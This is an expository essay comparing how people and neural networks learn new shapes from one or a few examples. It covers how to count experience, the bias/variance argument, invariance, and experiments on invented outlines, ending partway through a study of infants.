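# One example or many: how people and neural networks learn to recognise new shapes

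## What the question asks and how examples are counted

One-shot learning means learning to recognise a new category or object from a single example, and few-shot learning means doing so from a handful, usually two to about twenty. People are good at both. Someone who sees one letter of an alphabet they cannot read can usually pick it out later from among others, even in different handwriting. A neural network that starts from random settings and trains only on a picture of that letter cannot do this, because it can bring its error to zero by giving the same answer to every picture, and nothing in the training favours a better rule.

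Psychologists and computer scientists have drawn large conclusions from this contrast about what people bring to seeing and what networks lack. Whether the contrast is fair depends on whether one counts earlier visual experience, because the person has been looking at things for decades and the network has only just begun training.

### How a network learns from pictures

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. The network receives a picture as pixel values. Each layer of units computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, and the last layer gives a score for every possible label. The list of values in an intermediate layer is the network's representation of the picture. This list defines a point in a space where pictures that the network treats alike lie close together.

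Training changes the weights. The programmer defines an error E, which is large when the scores favour the wrong label. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight w, how E would change if w changed slightly, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing supervised learning dynamics*, used a refinement of this rule with η set to 0.001. They computed each step from four pictures, so six passes through their 36 training pictures took 54 steps.

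Many different settings of a network's weights will fit the same few pictures but classify the next one differently. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some ways of generalising over others, whether built in or acquired. A helpful bias lowers the sample complexity, the number of examples the learner needs to reach a given accuracy.

Connectionist psychologists had already proposed networks of this kind as a theory of the mind in the 1980s. They held that knowledge is spread across many weights rather than stored in explicit rules, and they generally preferred to build in very little. Today's deep networks descend from theirs but have more layers and are trained on far more data. The two designs that matter most for shape have different built-in assumptions about images. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position, so a filter that detects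 a corner at the top left also detects one at the bottom right. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images and has to learn more from the training data.

Researchers often start from trained weights instead of random ones. In pretraining, a network first learns from a large set of other images, commonly ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights further on the new task. Meta-learning makes the earlier training resemble the later test. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) describes training a network on tens of thousands of randomly generated one-shot problems before testing it on the test characters. In-context learning does not change the weights. The model receives the example as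 input together with the question, and its ability to use the example must come from earlier training.

The claim that a network learned a shape from one example would be true in any of these regimes, even though they involve quite different amounts of experience.

### Three tallies

The word "examples" can refer to pictures of the new shape, to the images a network processed in earlier training, or to everything a person has seen in life plus what evolution contributed. Only the pictures of the new shape are easy to count.

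Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, roughly estimated how many images a person sees. They multiplied waking time by the rate of eye fixations, about 2.6 a second in children aged four to six and 3.4 in adults. But a child who stares at one toy for ten minutes does not get 1,500 usefully different images of it, so they also made estimates that counted a new image only every second, every eight seconds or every minute. For an adult awake 16.5 hours a day, the estimates range from 360,000 to 74 million images a year, and nobody knows which end of that range is right.

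For networks, too, there is more than one way to count examples. One can count the different images in the training set, or count an image again each time the network processes it. The choice can change how networks compare with people. Huber and his co-authors tested how well children, adults and networks recognise familiar objects in distorted pictures, which is not the same as learning a new shape but raises the same counting problem. The networks had passed through their training sets between 2 and 90 times. One with 3.6 billion training photographs did about as well as 13- to 15-year-olds. It had processed 7.2 billion images, against 779 million for the teenagers even if every fixation counts as an image. On most ways of counting, the children needed fewer images. But a network with 14 million training photographs had seen about as many as children of six or seven, if one counts only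 different photographs for the network and uses one of the middle estimates for the child.

Estimates of how much human-like visual experience a network would need are even less stable. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated that a network would have to watch the world as a person does, mostly without labels, for a million to a billion years to match people on ImageNet. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, let network size and image resolution grow along with the amount of video, and the projection fell to 2.3 years.

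That figure is an extrapolation to four times the video, network size and pixel count of the largest network tested, which was trained on about 5,000 hours of video and had the right label among its top five guesses 71% of the time, against a target of 90%. The projection also assumes fine-tuning on 2% of ImageNet's labelled training pictures; with about 13,000 labels, roughly half as many, the projected accuracy is only 83.5%. Even so, the same researcher reached estimates that differ by a factor of at least several hundred thousand on the same benchmark, mainly by no longer keeping the network small and the pictures low-resolution. Any single number for how much experience a network needs is therefore suspect.

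| Learner | Examples of the new shape | Images in earlier training | Lifetime of seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | One, in a one-shot test | No separate training phase | Roughly 360,000 to 74 million images per adult year, and evolution before that |
| Network trained from random weights | Often thousands, such as 6,000 per digit in a standard set of handwritten digits | None | None |
| Pretrained network | One to a few dozen | From about a million photographs to 3.6 billion | None, though people chose its design |

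### Four tasks under one name

Experiments on one-shot recognition also differ in the learner's task. In the easiest task, the learner sees two pictures and judges whether they contain the same shape. This requires only some measure of similarity, and guessing is right half the time.

In another version, the learner gets one named example of each candidate and decides which candidate a new picture shows. The right candidate only has to be closer to the picture than the others are, so the difficulty depends heavily on what the others are. Telling a Greek letter from nineteen characters of other scripts is easier than telling it from nineteen other Greek letters. Lake and colleagues point out that the original test on Omniglot, a collection of characters from fifty alphabets, took the candidates in each trial from a single alphabet, and that many later tests did not.

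Members of a category differ, as individual dogs do, so to recognise new ones a learner has to judge how far the category extends. A single example contains no information about that. A learner that still gets the boundary roughly right must already know something about how categories of this sort tend to vary.

Finally, a learner may have to produce new members of the category, for instance by drawing another version of the letter that a judge cannot tell from one drawn by a person. A network trained only to assign labels cannot do this. People can usually do all four tasks after the same brief look, so a network that does as well as they do at matching has equalled only part of what they learned.

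### The claim, and the reply that adults are not beginners

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016; published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017) presents a strong form of the case against networks. It argues that people learn from fewer examples than networks do and learn richer representations, which they can use to draw, explain and recombine what they have seen. A child may need only a few hairbrushes or pineapples to grasp the category, whereas ImageNet supplies about a thousand pictures of each, and the standard digit set supplies 6,000 pictures of every digit. The paper calls networks "notoriously data hungry" and attributes this to their flexibility, following a 1992 argument about bias and variance.

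The claim covers only the kinds of concept that children pick up as the meanings of words. People learn concepts such as logarithms and electrons slowly, and machines are better than people at searching through financial data.

The benchmark provides six thousand pictures, but this doesn't show that a network needs that many. A network trained on all of them may have been nearly as accurate after seeing only a fraction. To measure sample complexity, one has to reduce the number of training examples step by step and see where accuracy drops.

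A reviewer of an early draft raised the more serious objection. Adults come to a new game or letter with years of experience of similar problems, the reviewer said, while the network starts with nothing, so the two are not really doing the same task. Lake and colleagues printed the objection and agreed with it, answering that "people never start completely from scratch" and that a machine meant to learn like a person has to begin with something comparable.

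Neither side thinks the adult is a blank slate, but they disagree about whether experience alone would close the gap between networks and people. Some advocates of deep learning expect that a network with enough pretraining would generalise much as people do, and they regard evolution as an immense pretraining phase for the human brain. Lake and colleagues thought this idea was worth exploring but doubted it was realistic. Different brain structures could evolve over millions of years, whereas training only adjusts the weights within a structure that someone has fixed. In their view, a learner benefits fully from earlier tasks only if it represents things as reusable parts and relations.

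They also counted the adult's experience narrowly. They estimated that most people know one alphabet or a few, which with some drawing amounts to at most a few hundred character-like shapes, a tiny pretraining set. But a person has also spent years looking at branches, cracks, cables and the edges of tables, and if these help with learning a new letter, the count runs to many millions. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as relevant experience, and an experiment with adults alone cannot settle it. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a driver looking out for pedestrians, who cannot set aside everything else they know about how pedestrians look and behave.

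### Conditions for a fair comparison

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long faced a similar problem. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) draws on such cases to distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it shows in a test. He proposes three ways to avoid mistaking differences in performance for differences in competence.

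One approach is to give machines human limits. Tiny changes that people don't notice can make a network label a photograph of a cat as a dog. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of the networks, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who saw the pictures briefly tended to say "dog" as well. Another approach is to have people work under the machines' limits. Networks have labelled patterned noise "crossword puzzle", which is more understandable given that they must choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

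Where neither is possible, Firestone would give each kind of learner its own version of the task. His example comes from *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020). Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object. When shown slightly less of the picture, people's accuracy fell by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while computer models' accuracy fell by only 0.14. The researchers inferred that people use features the models lack, but they had chosen the crops based on people's responses. When Funke and colleagues let a network find its own smallest recognisable crops, the network's accuracy fell by 0.99 with slightly less of the picture.

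In their checklist, they advise researchers to align test conditions and isolate the one difference they care about. They also warn against assuming that a mechanism which can solve a task is the only one that can, extending a result to untested conditions, and reading human ways of seeing into a machine's success. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95%, while people scored 88%. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness, whereas people who saw white lines instead of black ones scored 90.5%. The network's high score on the original task therefore doesn't show that it had learned what a closed shape is. A second network, which could use only patches 33 pixels wide, reached nearly 90% on the original task, so it is possible to do well at it without following an outline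 all the way round.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between human-level performance, which means equal accuracy, and human-like performance, which also means similar errors and similar uncertainty. The outline network was more accurate than people on the pictures it had trained for, but its performance was not human-like at all.

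Even researchers who accept these conditions can disagree about a result. Firestone's example of a difference that remains under them is judging whether two abstract shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best of several CNNs was still not reliably above chance after a million. Funke and colleagues then trained a deeper network, pretrained on ImageNet, and got high accuracy on every problem in the set from 28,000 pictures. This shows that such networks can learn the relation, though from far more examples than people needed. With only 1,000 pictures, the network did worse on same-or-different problems than on spatial ones, but Funke and colleagues refused to count this as a difference from people. They argued that people have already had a great deal of practice at visual reasoning, and might show the same weakness if they had to learn both kinds of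 problem from scratch. This can't be tested directly, because every adult has had that practice.

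## Handwritten digits and the 1992 argument for built-in assumptions

Lake and colleagues explained networks' need for data with an argument from *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, by Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992). A learner that starts with few assumptions can fit almost any pattern, so it needs many examples before its answers stop depending on which ones it got. A learner that does well from a few examples must therefore have started with suitable assumptions. Geman and colleagues concluded that the networks of their day were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception". They thought faster computers wouldn't help, because the networks lacked examples.

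### Two sources of error

Suppose many people train the same kind of network on the same task, each with a different random sample of examples. Write f_D(x) for the output that a network trained on sample D gives to picture x, f̄(x) for the average output over all samples, and g(x) for the correct output. With E meaning the average over samples, the expected squared error splits in two:

E[(f_D(x) − g(x))²] = (f̄(x) − g(x))² + E[(f_D(x) − f̄(x))²]

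The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the networks' average output is from g(x). The second is the variance, which measures how much their outputs differ from one another. The equation comes from writing f_D(x) − g(x) as (f_D(x) − f̄(x)) + (f̄(x) − g(x)), squaring it and taking the average. The cross term disappears because f_D(x) − f̄(x) averages to zero.

A learner that answers "3" to every picture has no variance, because the data never change its answer, but its bias is large. Another learner memorises its examples and gives each new picture the label of the most similar one. With enough examples it has little bias, but a single smudged 3 in the sample can change its answer to many new pictures.

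Bias in this statistical sense is systematic error, which is different from an inductive bias. A strong inductive bias of the right kind lowers the variance and adds hardly any error. Geman and colleagues used the word "bias" for both, and called a bias harmless if the learner could still approximate the correct answer well.

In theory, one can avoid the choice by enlarging the network slowly as the training set grows, so that both terms shrink to zero. A network with no special assumptions would then eventually read every legible character. Geman and colleagues accepted the theorem but thought it had little practical use. Characters vary in style, size, position, stroke width and lighting, and no realistic sample covers all the combinations. The network has to extrapolate to the rest, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to do so correctly.

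### Twenty examples of each digit

Their main experiment used 1,200 handwritten digits, each on a 16-by-16 grid of black or white pixels. Twelve people had written each digit ten times, copying a standard model. This made the task rather easy, so the researchers flipped each pixel with a probability of 0.2. They kept 600 digits for testing and repeatedly drew training samples of 200 from the rest, with 20 of each digit. To estimate bias and variance separately, they compared learners trained on different samples (100 for the simpler methods, usually 50 for networks).

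One of the simpler methods averaged the labels of the k stored digits that differed from a new digit in the fewest pixels. Increasing k lowered the variance and raised the bias, as the theory predicts.

The networks had one layer of hidden units between input and output. With four hidden units, the total error was lowest after about 100 training steps. Further training improved the fit to the training digits, but the variance grew and accuracy on the test digits got worse. Larger networks, with up to 24 hidden units, generally had less bias and more variance. Even when the researchers stopped training at the best moment, the mean squared error never fell much below 2. By their rule of thumb, this means the networks misclassified about 40% of the digits, compared with 90% for guessing.

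They then went back to the clean digits and changed how the nearest-neighbour method measured distance. Counting mismatched pixels gives a large distance between a digit and a copy of itself shifted one column to the right. Elastic matching, the new measure, calculated how much one digit had to be deformed to turn it into the other. Shifts added nothing to this distance, and a slightly different angle in a stroke added little. The nearest-neighbour method had done about as well as the best network when it counted pixels, and it did significantly better with elastic matching, from the same number of examples.

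This comparison is better evidence for the argument than the networks' poor scores, because the only thing that changed was an assumption about which differences between digits matter. But the researchers already knew a lot about digits when they chose the new measure, so the result shows that the right assumption helps without showing how a learner might acquire it.

### What very large networks changed

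In the networks with the most hidden units, the variance dipped when it should have kept rising. Geman and colleagues attributed this to complications in training, perhaps including their decision to stop it early. Later work suggests that the trade-off itself is different in large networks.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained networks on photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks fitted the labels perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same kinds of network also fitted the training set perfectly, yet they classified most new photographs correctly. By the 1992 argument, a network flexible enough to memorise random labels should have had such high variance that it classified new photographs poorly.

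Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, described a pattern now known as double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. Beyond that size the error falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, measured bias and variance separately and found that variance can fall as networks get wider.

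A common explanation is that a model at the peak can fit the data in very few ways, and these may be highly irregular. A much larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find the smoother ones. That tendency is also an inductive bias, although nobody designed it for recognising digits.

The equation still holds because it is an algebraic identity, but a large number of weights no longer implies high variance. Training sets also turned out to be large enough, at least for digits. Miller, Matsakis and Viola (2000), in *Learning from One Example Through Shared Densities on Transforms*, reported that convolutional networks trained on 6,000 examples of each digit were already close to human accuracy.

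None of this helps with a single example, which still contains no information about how far its category extends.

### How invariance saves examples

Geman and colleagues imagined building in a representation that stays the same however an object appears, so that learning a new object would mean "merely storing a label". Suppose a letter can appear at any of 100 positions and in 5 sizes. A learner that compares raw pixels has to store 100 × 5 = 500 pictures of it, but a learner whose representation ignores position and size needs only one. Experimenters have measured some tolerance of this kind in human vision. However, such a learner cannot distinguish things that differ only in what it ignores. If it also ignored rotation, it would confuse 6 with 9.

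Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, derived a similar saving for a learner that separates categories with a flat boundary. Let n be the number of examples it needs to get within ε of the best achievable error, with a probability of failure of at most δ. Then

n ∝ (1/ε²) · log(N/δ)

Here N is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the space of boundaries the learner can choose from. In d dimensions N grows like (1/ε)^d, so its logarithm, and with it n, grows in proportion to d. A picture of p × p pixels has p² dimensions. If the object fills only k × k pixels and always sits in the centre, only k² of them matter, and the learner needs fewer examples by a factor of

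p² / k² = (p/k)²

When the picture is ten times as wide as the object, the factor is 100. This is also the object's number of non-overlapping positions, so the derivation agrees with the 100 positions in the example, but it doesn't cover the five sizes. In *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (2013), Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues proved the result for shifts and conjectured that similar reasoning holds for a wider class of transformations.

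The factor also doesn't determine how many examples are still needed. A learner that needed 6,000 examples when the object could be anywhere in the picture would still need about 60 when it was centred, because members of a category differ in other ways too. To see how much these differences matter, Anselmi and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of cars and aeroplanes. When position, size, lighting and viewpoint were the same in every picture, a simple comparison of pixels did well after one training picture per category. But the researchers had aligned the pictures themselves, and cars and aeroplanes have very different outlines.

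A learner also needs some way of becoming invariant before it meets the new object. Anselmi and colleagues proposed that it store some unrelated picture, called a template, at every position. When a new letter appears, the learner multiplies it pixel by pixel with each stored copy of the template and adds up the products, which gives one match score per copy. Moving the letter has the same effect on the match as moving the template the opposite way:

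⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩

where I is the letter, t the template, g a shift and ⟨ , ⟩ the sum of products. If the letter moves, the same scores therefore turn up in a different order, and their average or their histogram stays the same. One template isn't enough to tell many letters apart, but the number of templates required grows only with the logarithm of the number of images to be distinguished.

The learner can recognise a letter at positions where it never saw that letter if it has already watched other things move. This works exactly for shifts, changes of size and rotations in the picture plane. It works only approximately for a face turning sideways, and in that case the things it watched earlier must also be faces.

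### Shared filters, and parts with relations

Convolutional networks, which LeCun and colleagues applied to handwritten digits from 1989, have some of this invariance built in. They share filters across positions and use pooling, which takes the average or maximum of a filter's responses over neighbouring positions so that the exact position matters less. The design assumes that image statistics are much the same everywhere and that pixels depend mainly on their neighbours. A passage in lecture slides by Ungar, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, calls these assumptions "strong and mostly correct". But shared filters don't provide invariance to size, slant or handwriting style.

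Hummel and Biederman, in *Dynamic Binding in a Neural Network for Shape Recognition* (1992), built much more into the design of their network. It took a line drawing and described the object as a set of simple volumes, such as bricks, cones and cylinders, and the relations between them. A table lamp might be described as a cone above a cylinder. The description gives positions and sizes only in relative terms, so it stays the same when the whole drawing moves or grows.

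The network had to keep track of which property belonged to which part. If the units for "cone", "cylinder", "above" and "below" are all active at once, there is no way to tell whether the cone is on top. Hummel and Biederman solved this by making the units for each part fire in step with one another and out of step with the units for other parts. For a cone on top of a cylinder, "cone" fired with "above", and "cylinder" with "below".

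Such a network represents a new object as a new combination of familiar parts, so one view can be enough to store it. The assumptions suit lamps and suitcases but are much less help with faces, which all have the same parts in nearly the same arrangement, or with a bush, which has no obvious parts of this kind.

### The first one-shot systems

Miller and colleagues took their assumptions about digits from handwritten letters. They started with 100 copies of the letter A. An algorithm shifted, rotated, stretched and slanted each copy in small steps, keeping a step only if it made the 100 images match better, pixel by pixel. Reversing these adjustments gave a sample of the distortions that occur in people's handwriting.

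The researchers then chose one typical example of each digit and applied all the distortions to it, producing an artificial training set. To classify a new digit, the system aligned it with each of the ten sets and compared the results. The best version also penalised matches that required an unusual distortion, because otherwise an 8 squeezed to a tenth of its width would closely match a 1.

| Real examples of each digit | Direct comparison | With alignment | With alignment and a cost for unusual distortions |
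|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% correct | 60.0% | 89.3% |
| 1,000 | 92.5% | 87.3% | 96.4% |

Using one example of each digit and what it had learned from the letter A, the system came within about three percentage points of a method that compared each digit directly with 1,000 examples. The researchers admitted that they had made the task easier by choosing typical examples by hand instead of at random.

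Fei-Fei, Fergus and Perona (2006), in *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories*, applied the same idea to photographs. They described each category by a probabilistic model with parameters θ, and used categories learned earlier to estimate which values of θ were plausible in general. One or a few pictures of a new category then updated this estimate by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | pictures) ∝ p(pictures | θ) · p(θ)

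The last factor is the knowledge carried over from other categories. When there is only one picture, this knowledge reduces the variance by keeping the model from taking on every peculiarity of that picture. An earlier version, *A Bayesian Approach to Unsupervised One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (2003), used faces, motorbikes, aeroplanes and spotted cats. The system learned three of these categories first, then the fourth from one to five pictures. The 2006 paper maintains that earlier categories can help however different they are from the new one.

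### Whether the assumptions must be innate

Geman and colleagues wrote that important properties must be "built-in or 'hard-wired'", and that experience might tune them later. Their mathematics supports a weaker conclusion, that a learner must already favour the right generalisations to learn a shape from one example. That preference could come from evolution, an engineer or experience with other shapes, and the equation is the same in each case. Miller suggested in his doctoral thesis, *Learning from one example in machine vision by sharing probability densities*, that people's ability to learn from one example comes partly from statistical knowledge they acquired elsewhere.

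Learning the preference also takes examples, but the learner doesn't need them again for each new shape. In the example with 100 positions and 5 sizes, a learner that stored 50 templates in every placement would need 50 × 500 = 25,000 unlabelled pictures. It would then need one picture for each new letter, whereas the learner that compares raw pixels needs 500. After about 50 letters, the learner with templates would have used fewer pictures in total.

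The learned systems also had built-in assumptions, as a defender of the 1992 position could point out. Miller and colleagues decided in advance that handwriting varies by shifts, rotations, stretches and slants, and used the letter A only to learn how common each distortion was. They also assumed that digits vary in the same way as the letter A, which examples of the letter A alone could not show. But these assumptions are far more general than innate knowledge of digits. Experiments that control what a learner has seen, including those with newly hatched chicks, can test how general such assumptions can be.

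## What people infer from one unfamiliar outline

If learning a shape from one example requires a learner to already favour the right generalisations, then adults, who can do this, must have such preferences. Psychologists study these preferences by showing people outlines of made-up objects. People can't rely on what they know about particular animals or tools to interpret these outlines, but they still bring decades of experience of how shapes vary.

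### One example does not fix a category

Suppose someone sees a blob with three spikes and hears that it is a "blicket". Blickets could be blobs with exactly three spikes, spiky things of any kind, or only things that match this one in every detail. If there are N possible shapes and any set of them could be a category, there are 2^N categories, and 2^(N−1) of them contain the blob. With ten shapes, 512 of the 1,024 categories contain it. Any other shape is in 256 of those 512, so a learner that considers every category equally likely still gives that shape a 50% chance of being a blicket.

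A single example doesn't determine where a category ends, so an experimenter can't check people's answers against the true category. The experimenter can compare them with the rule that generated the shapes, which participants never see, or with other people's answers. High accuracy then means that people guessed the rule or agreed with one another. A network that draws the boundary somewhere else is less human-like, but the example alone doesn't show that it is wrong.

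### One sample or sixteen

Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming (2019), in *One-shot categorization of novel object classes in humans*, tested 500 people on 20 classes of invented shapes. Each display showed a test shape alongside either one or sixteen samples of a class, and the participant said whether the test shape belonged to that class. A shape is no longer new once someone has seen it, so the researchers recruited many people online and had each person judge each class only once, apart from two trials that checked their attention.

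The same researchers later released the displays and answers, and *A dataset for evaluating one-shot categorization of novel object classes* (Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming, 2020) describes them in detail. Every class came from a base shape. The researchers altered its shape skeleton, the set of centre lines that run through the body and limbs like a stick figure, to give the limbs new lengths, widths, positions and angles. Test shapes lay at 25 distances from the base shape, with ten displays at each distance. That makes 20 × 2 × 25 × 10 = 10,000 displays. 500 people gave 20 answers each, so every display received one answer.

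People's answers depended systematically on how many samples they saw and how much the samples varied. To find out what people were comparing, the researchers tried to predict the answers with two models. One was AlexNet, a CNN that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as well as people do. The other, ShapeComp, combines more than 100 measurements of an outline. *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* (Morgenstern, Hartmann and colleagues, 2021) lists 109, from area to elaborate descriptions of the contour. One measurement, solidity, is the shape's area divided by the area inside a rubber band stretched around it. Solidity changes a lot when a shape swells but stays the same when it rotates, while the direction of the shape's long axis changes with rotation and is much less sensitive to swelling. A model that combines many measurements can therefore detect kinds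 of change that any single one would miss.

If a_k and b_k are the values of measurement k for shapes a and b, scaled to a common range, one can write the distance between the shapes as

D(a, b)² = Σ_k w_k · (a_k − b_k)²

where the weight w_k determines how much measurement k counts. With sixteen samples, both models agreed with people's answers without any fitted parameters. With one sample, each object needed its own feature weights.

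The weights can change which test shape is closer to the example. Suppose the example is a smooth body with a curl, and only the body and the curl are measured. The first test shape has a similar curl on a different body, with differences of 0.6 for the body and 0.1 for the curl. The second has a similar body and hardly any curl, with differences of 0.2 and 0.5. With equal weights, the squared distances are 0.37 and 0.29, so the second shape is closer. If the curl's squared difference counts four times as much, the distances become 0.40 and 1.04, and the first shape is closer. Someone who thinks the curl defines the class will choose the first shape, but a model with equal weights will predict the second.

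Morgenstern and colleagues concluded that people who see many samples rely on a fixed set of simple features, while people who see one actively look for whatever is characteristic of that object. The claim about many samples is well supported, since the models had no free parameters to adjust. The claim about one sample is more speculative, because models with separate weights for every object are very flexible, and a good fit doesn't explain how a person arrives at the weights. Still, the result is evidence against the simplest account of one-shot judgement, in which people measure overall similarity in the same way for every object and say yes if it is high enough. The result also applies to both models, so the difficulty with one sample isn't specific to neural networks.

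An earlier version of the task suggested that people use a more elaborate process even with many samples. In a workshop abstract, *Determining visual shape features for novel object classes*, Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming (2017) reported that people's answers were best described by models that included how the skeletal parts varied within a class. But they compared these models only with simple ones based on the shapes' area and the Euclidean distance between them. A simple model with over a hundred measurements was later good enough for sixteen samples. Whether people seem to need a deep understanding of a shape therefore depends partly on the quality of the shallow model they are compared with.

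### Drawing another member of the class

In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) asked people to draw new members of a class, because someone can judge whether two shapes belong together without imagining any others. Other researchers have used a similar approach with handwritten characters. Seventeen participants saw eight invented outlines, one at a time, on a tablet. Each outline had a main body and up to five parts, such as a spike, an indentation or a twirl. For each outline, participants were told to draw twelve new objects that belonged to the same category but weren't copies, which gave 1,632 drawings in total.

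The researchers also checked whether the drawings were just careless copies. They had fifteen other people copy the outlines as accurately as they could. Another fifteen then saw a copy beside one of the drawings and had to say which was the copy. They were right 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The drawings weren't arbitrary doodles either. Another group sorted 320 of them by the outline they came from and got 86% right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They got 79% right even for the drawings least like their originals.

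A sorter's choice counted as right if it was the outline the drawer had been looking at, so the 86% measures agreement between people. The eight outlines also differed a good deal, and sorters might have done much worse if all eight had been, for example, bodies with a single spike.

Participants who drew new shapes from an outline kept its mix of straight and curved edges and many of its parts, but often changed the parts' size, length or angle. The share of straight edges in the originals and the share in the drawings had a correlation of 0.99. When other participants marked matching parts, they found a counterpart for 71% of an outline's area in drawings of the same class, but for only 18% in drawings of another class.

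There is less evidence about the order of the parts. The order around the outline can only change if there are at least three matching parts, and participants marked that many in only 30% of trials. They often marked several spikes as one part. In the cases that Tiedemann and colleagues could analyse, the order was the same as in the original 77% of the time, reversed 7% of the time and shuffled 17% of the time.

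Some parts of a shape affected how people classified it far more than others. Ten people marked the most distinctive parts of the outlines and drawings, and they largely agreed, although nobody had told them what "distinctive" meant. The researchers then replaced the most distinctive part of some drawings with the most distinctive part of an outline from another class. For comparison, they replaced an equally long but undistinctive stretch of the same drawings. Sorters put 69% of the drawings with an undistinctive replacement in their original class, but only 32% of those with a distinctive one. In most cases, the new part drew the whole shape towards the class it came from, though it often made up only a small share of the contour.

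This fits well with the weights that ShapeComp and AlexNet needed when there was one sample. If people treat the twirl as the mark of one class and the indentation as the mark of another, no single set of weights will predict their judgements about both. However, the researchers drew the outlines by hand and deliberately gave some of them an odd feature. They point out that such features may be rarer in natural objects, and that the agreement shows that experimenters and participants share assumptions about what is important.

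### Generating or comparing

Tiedemann and colleagues argue that the people who drew new shapes used a generative model, which is an idea of how the example was made that is detailed enough to make others. For instance, a pencil that wanders at random hardly ever draws a straight line, so straight edges are evidence of a process that produces them. A person who infers this will keep the edges straight in new drawings. The exact angle of a limb is weaker evidence about the process, so it can vary. In most earlier experiments, participants could have just compared the shapes in front of them, but a person drawing a new shape has to invent it.

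Someone who only compares features could still do much of this. They might stretch a limb or move a spike, then check whether the most noticeable features still look enough like the original's. This would produce varied drawings that kept their distinctive parts. The sorters needed a generative model even less, because they could compare each drawing with all eight outlines. The results of replacing distinctive parts follow from either account. The drawings show that people can produce acceptable new members from one example and agree on what should stay the same, but not that people have a model of how the shapes came about. The researchers offer their account of the drawers' strategies as speculation.

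A stricter test is to write down a generative model and see whether it predicts people's choices better than a comparison of features does. Destler, Singh and Feldman (2023), in *Skeleton-Based Shape Similarity*, did this with the shape skeleton. In the version that Blum proposed in 1967, the skeleton consists of lines of local symmetry between opposite sides of the outline. Feldman and Singh later treated finding the skeleton as a problem of inference. For an outline x, they look for the skeleton S with the highest

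p(S | x) ∝ p(x | S) · p(S)

The first factor on the right is higher if the skeleton fits the outline well, and the second is lower if the skeleton has many branches. A small bump in the outline therefore gets its own branch only if the branch improves the fit enough to offset the drop in the second factor.

Two shapes a and b are similar, on this account, if they probably came from the same skeleton. Destler and colleagues compare one shared skeleton C with two separate skeletons A and B:

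BF = [p(a | C) · p(b | C)] / [p(a | A) · p(b | B)]

The shared skeleton has only the branches common to both shapes, and every branch that must be added or removed to get from it to either shape lowers the similarity score. A cat and a dog are rated more similar than a cat and a hammer because turning one skeleton into the other takes less change.

In ten experiments with ten people each, participants saw one to three examples of a class, sometimes with a shape that didn't belong to it, and picked other members from a grid of 36 shapes. The generative measure predicted their choices best in all ten, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. A simple model that lines up two contours and sums the distances between corresponding points usually came second. When Destler and colleagues added a contour comparison to their own measure, its predictions improved substantially.

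These results favour the generative account, but the comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers had generated the shapes from their own skeletal model, so the shapes varied in the way the model assumes. On the animal outlines from the 2021 ShapeComp work, the generative measure's correlations with people's similarity judgements were between 0.16 and 0.46, weaker than ShapeComp's. The experiments also illustrate how little people can tell from one example about the size of a class. Destler and colleagues note that the task has "no correct answer". Participants chose 6.3 shapes on average, but the researchers had told them that most people choose about seven, which may have influenced how far they extended each class.

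The evidence supports a modest version of the generative account. People who see one shape seem to know which of its features can vary and which should stay the same, and they treat different features as essential in different shapes. They may work this out from a model of how shapes arise or from a comparison that gives more weight to unusual features. The drawings are compatible with both explanations.

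### Infants and the shape skeleton

Adults could have learned all this from the thousands of objects they have seen and named. Some psychologists think children come to rely on overall shape because learning names draws their attention to it. In *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2022) tested 82 infants aged 6 to 12 months. Infants of this age understand about seven words and mostly see about ten common objects, although from a great many angles.

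Each infant watched a video of one invented object turning back and forth until the infant's looking time halved, or for at most 24 trials. The infant then saw two other objects in alternation. Both had a new surface form (for instance, more tapered or more bulging parts), but only one had the same skeleton as the first object. Infants usually look longer at what seems new to them, and 25 of 34 looked longer at the object with the different skeleton.

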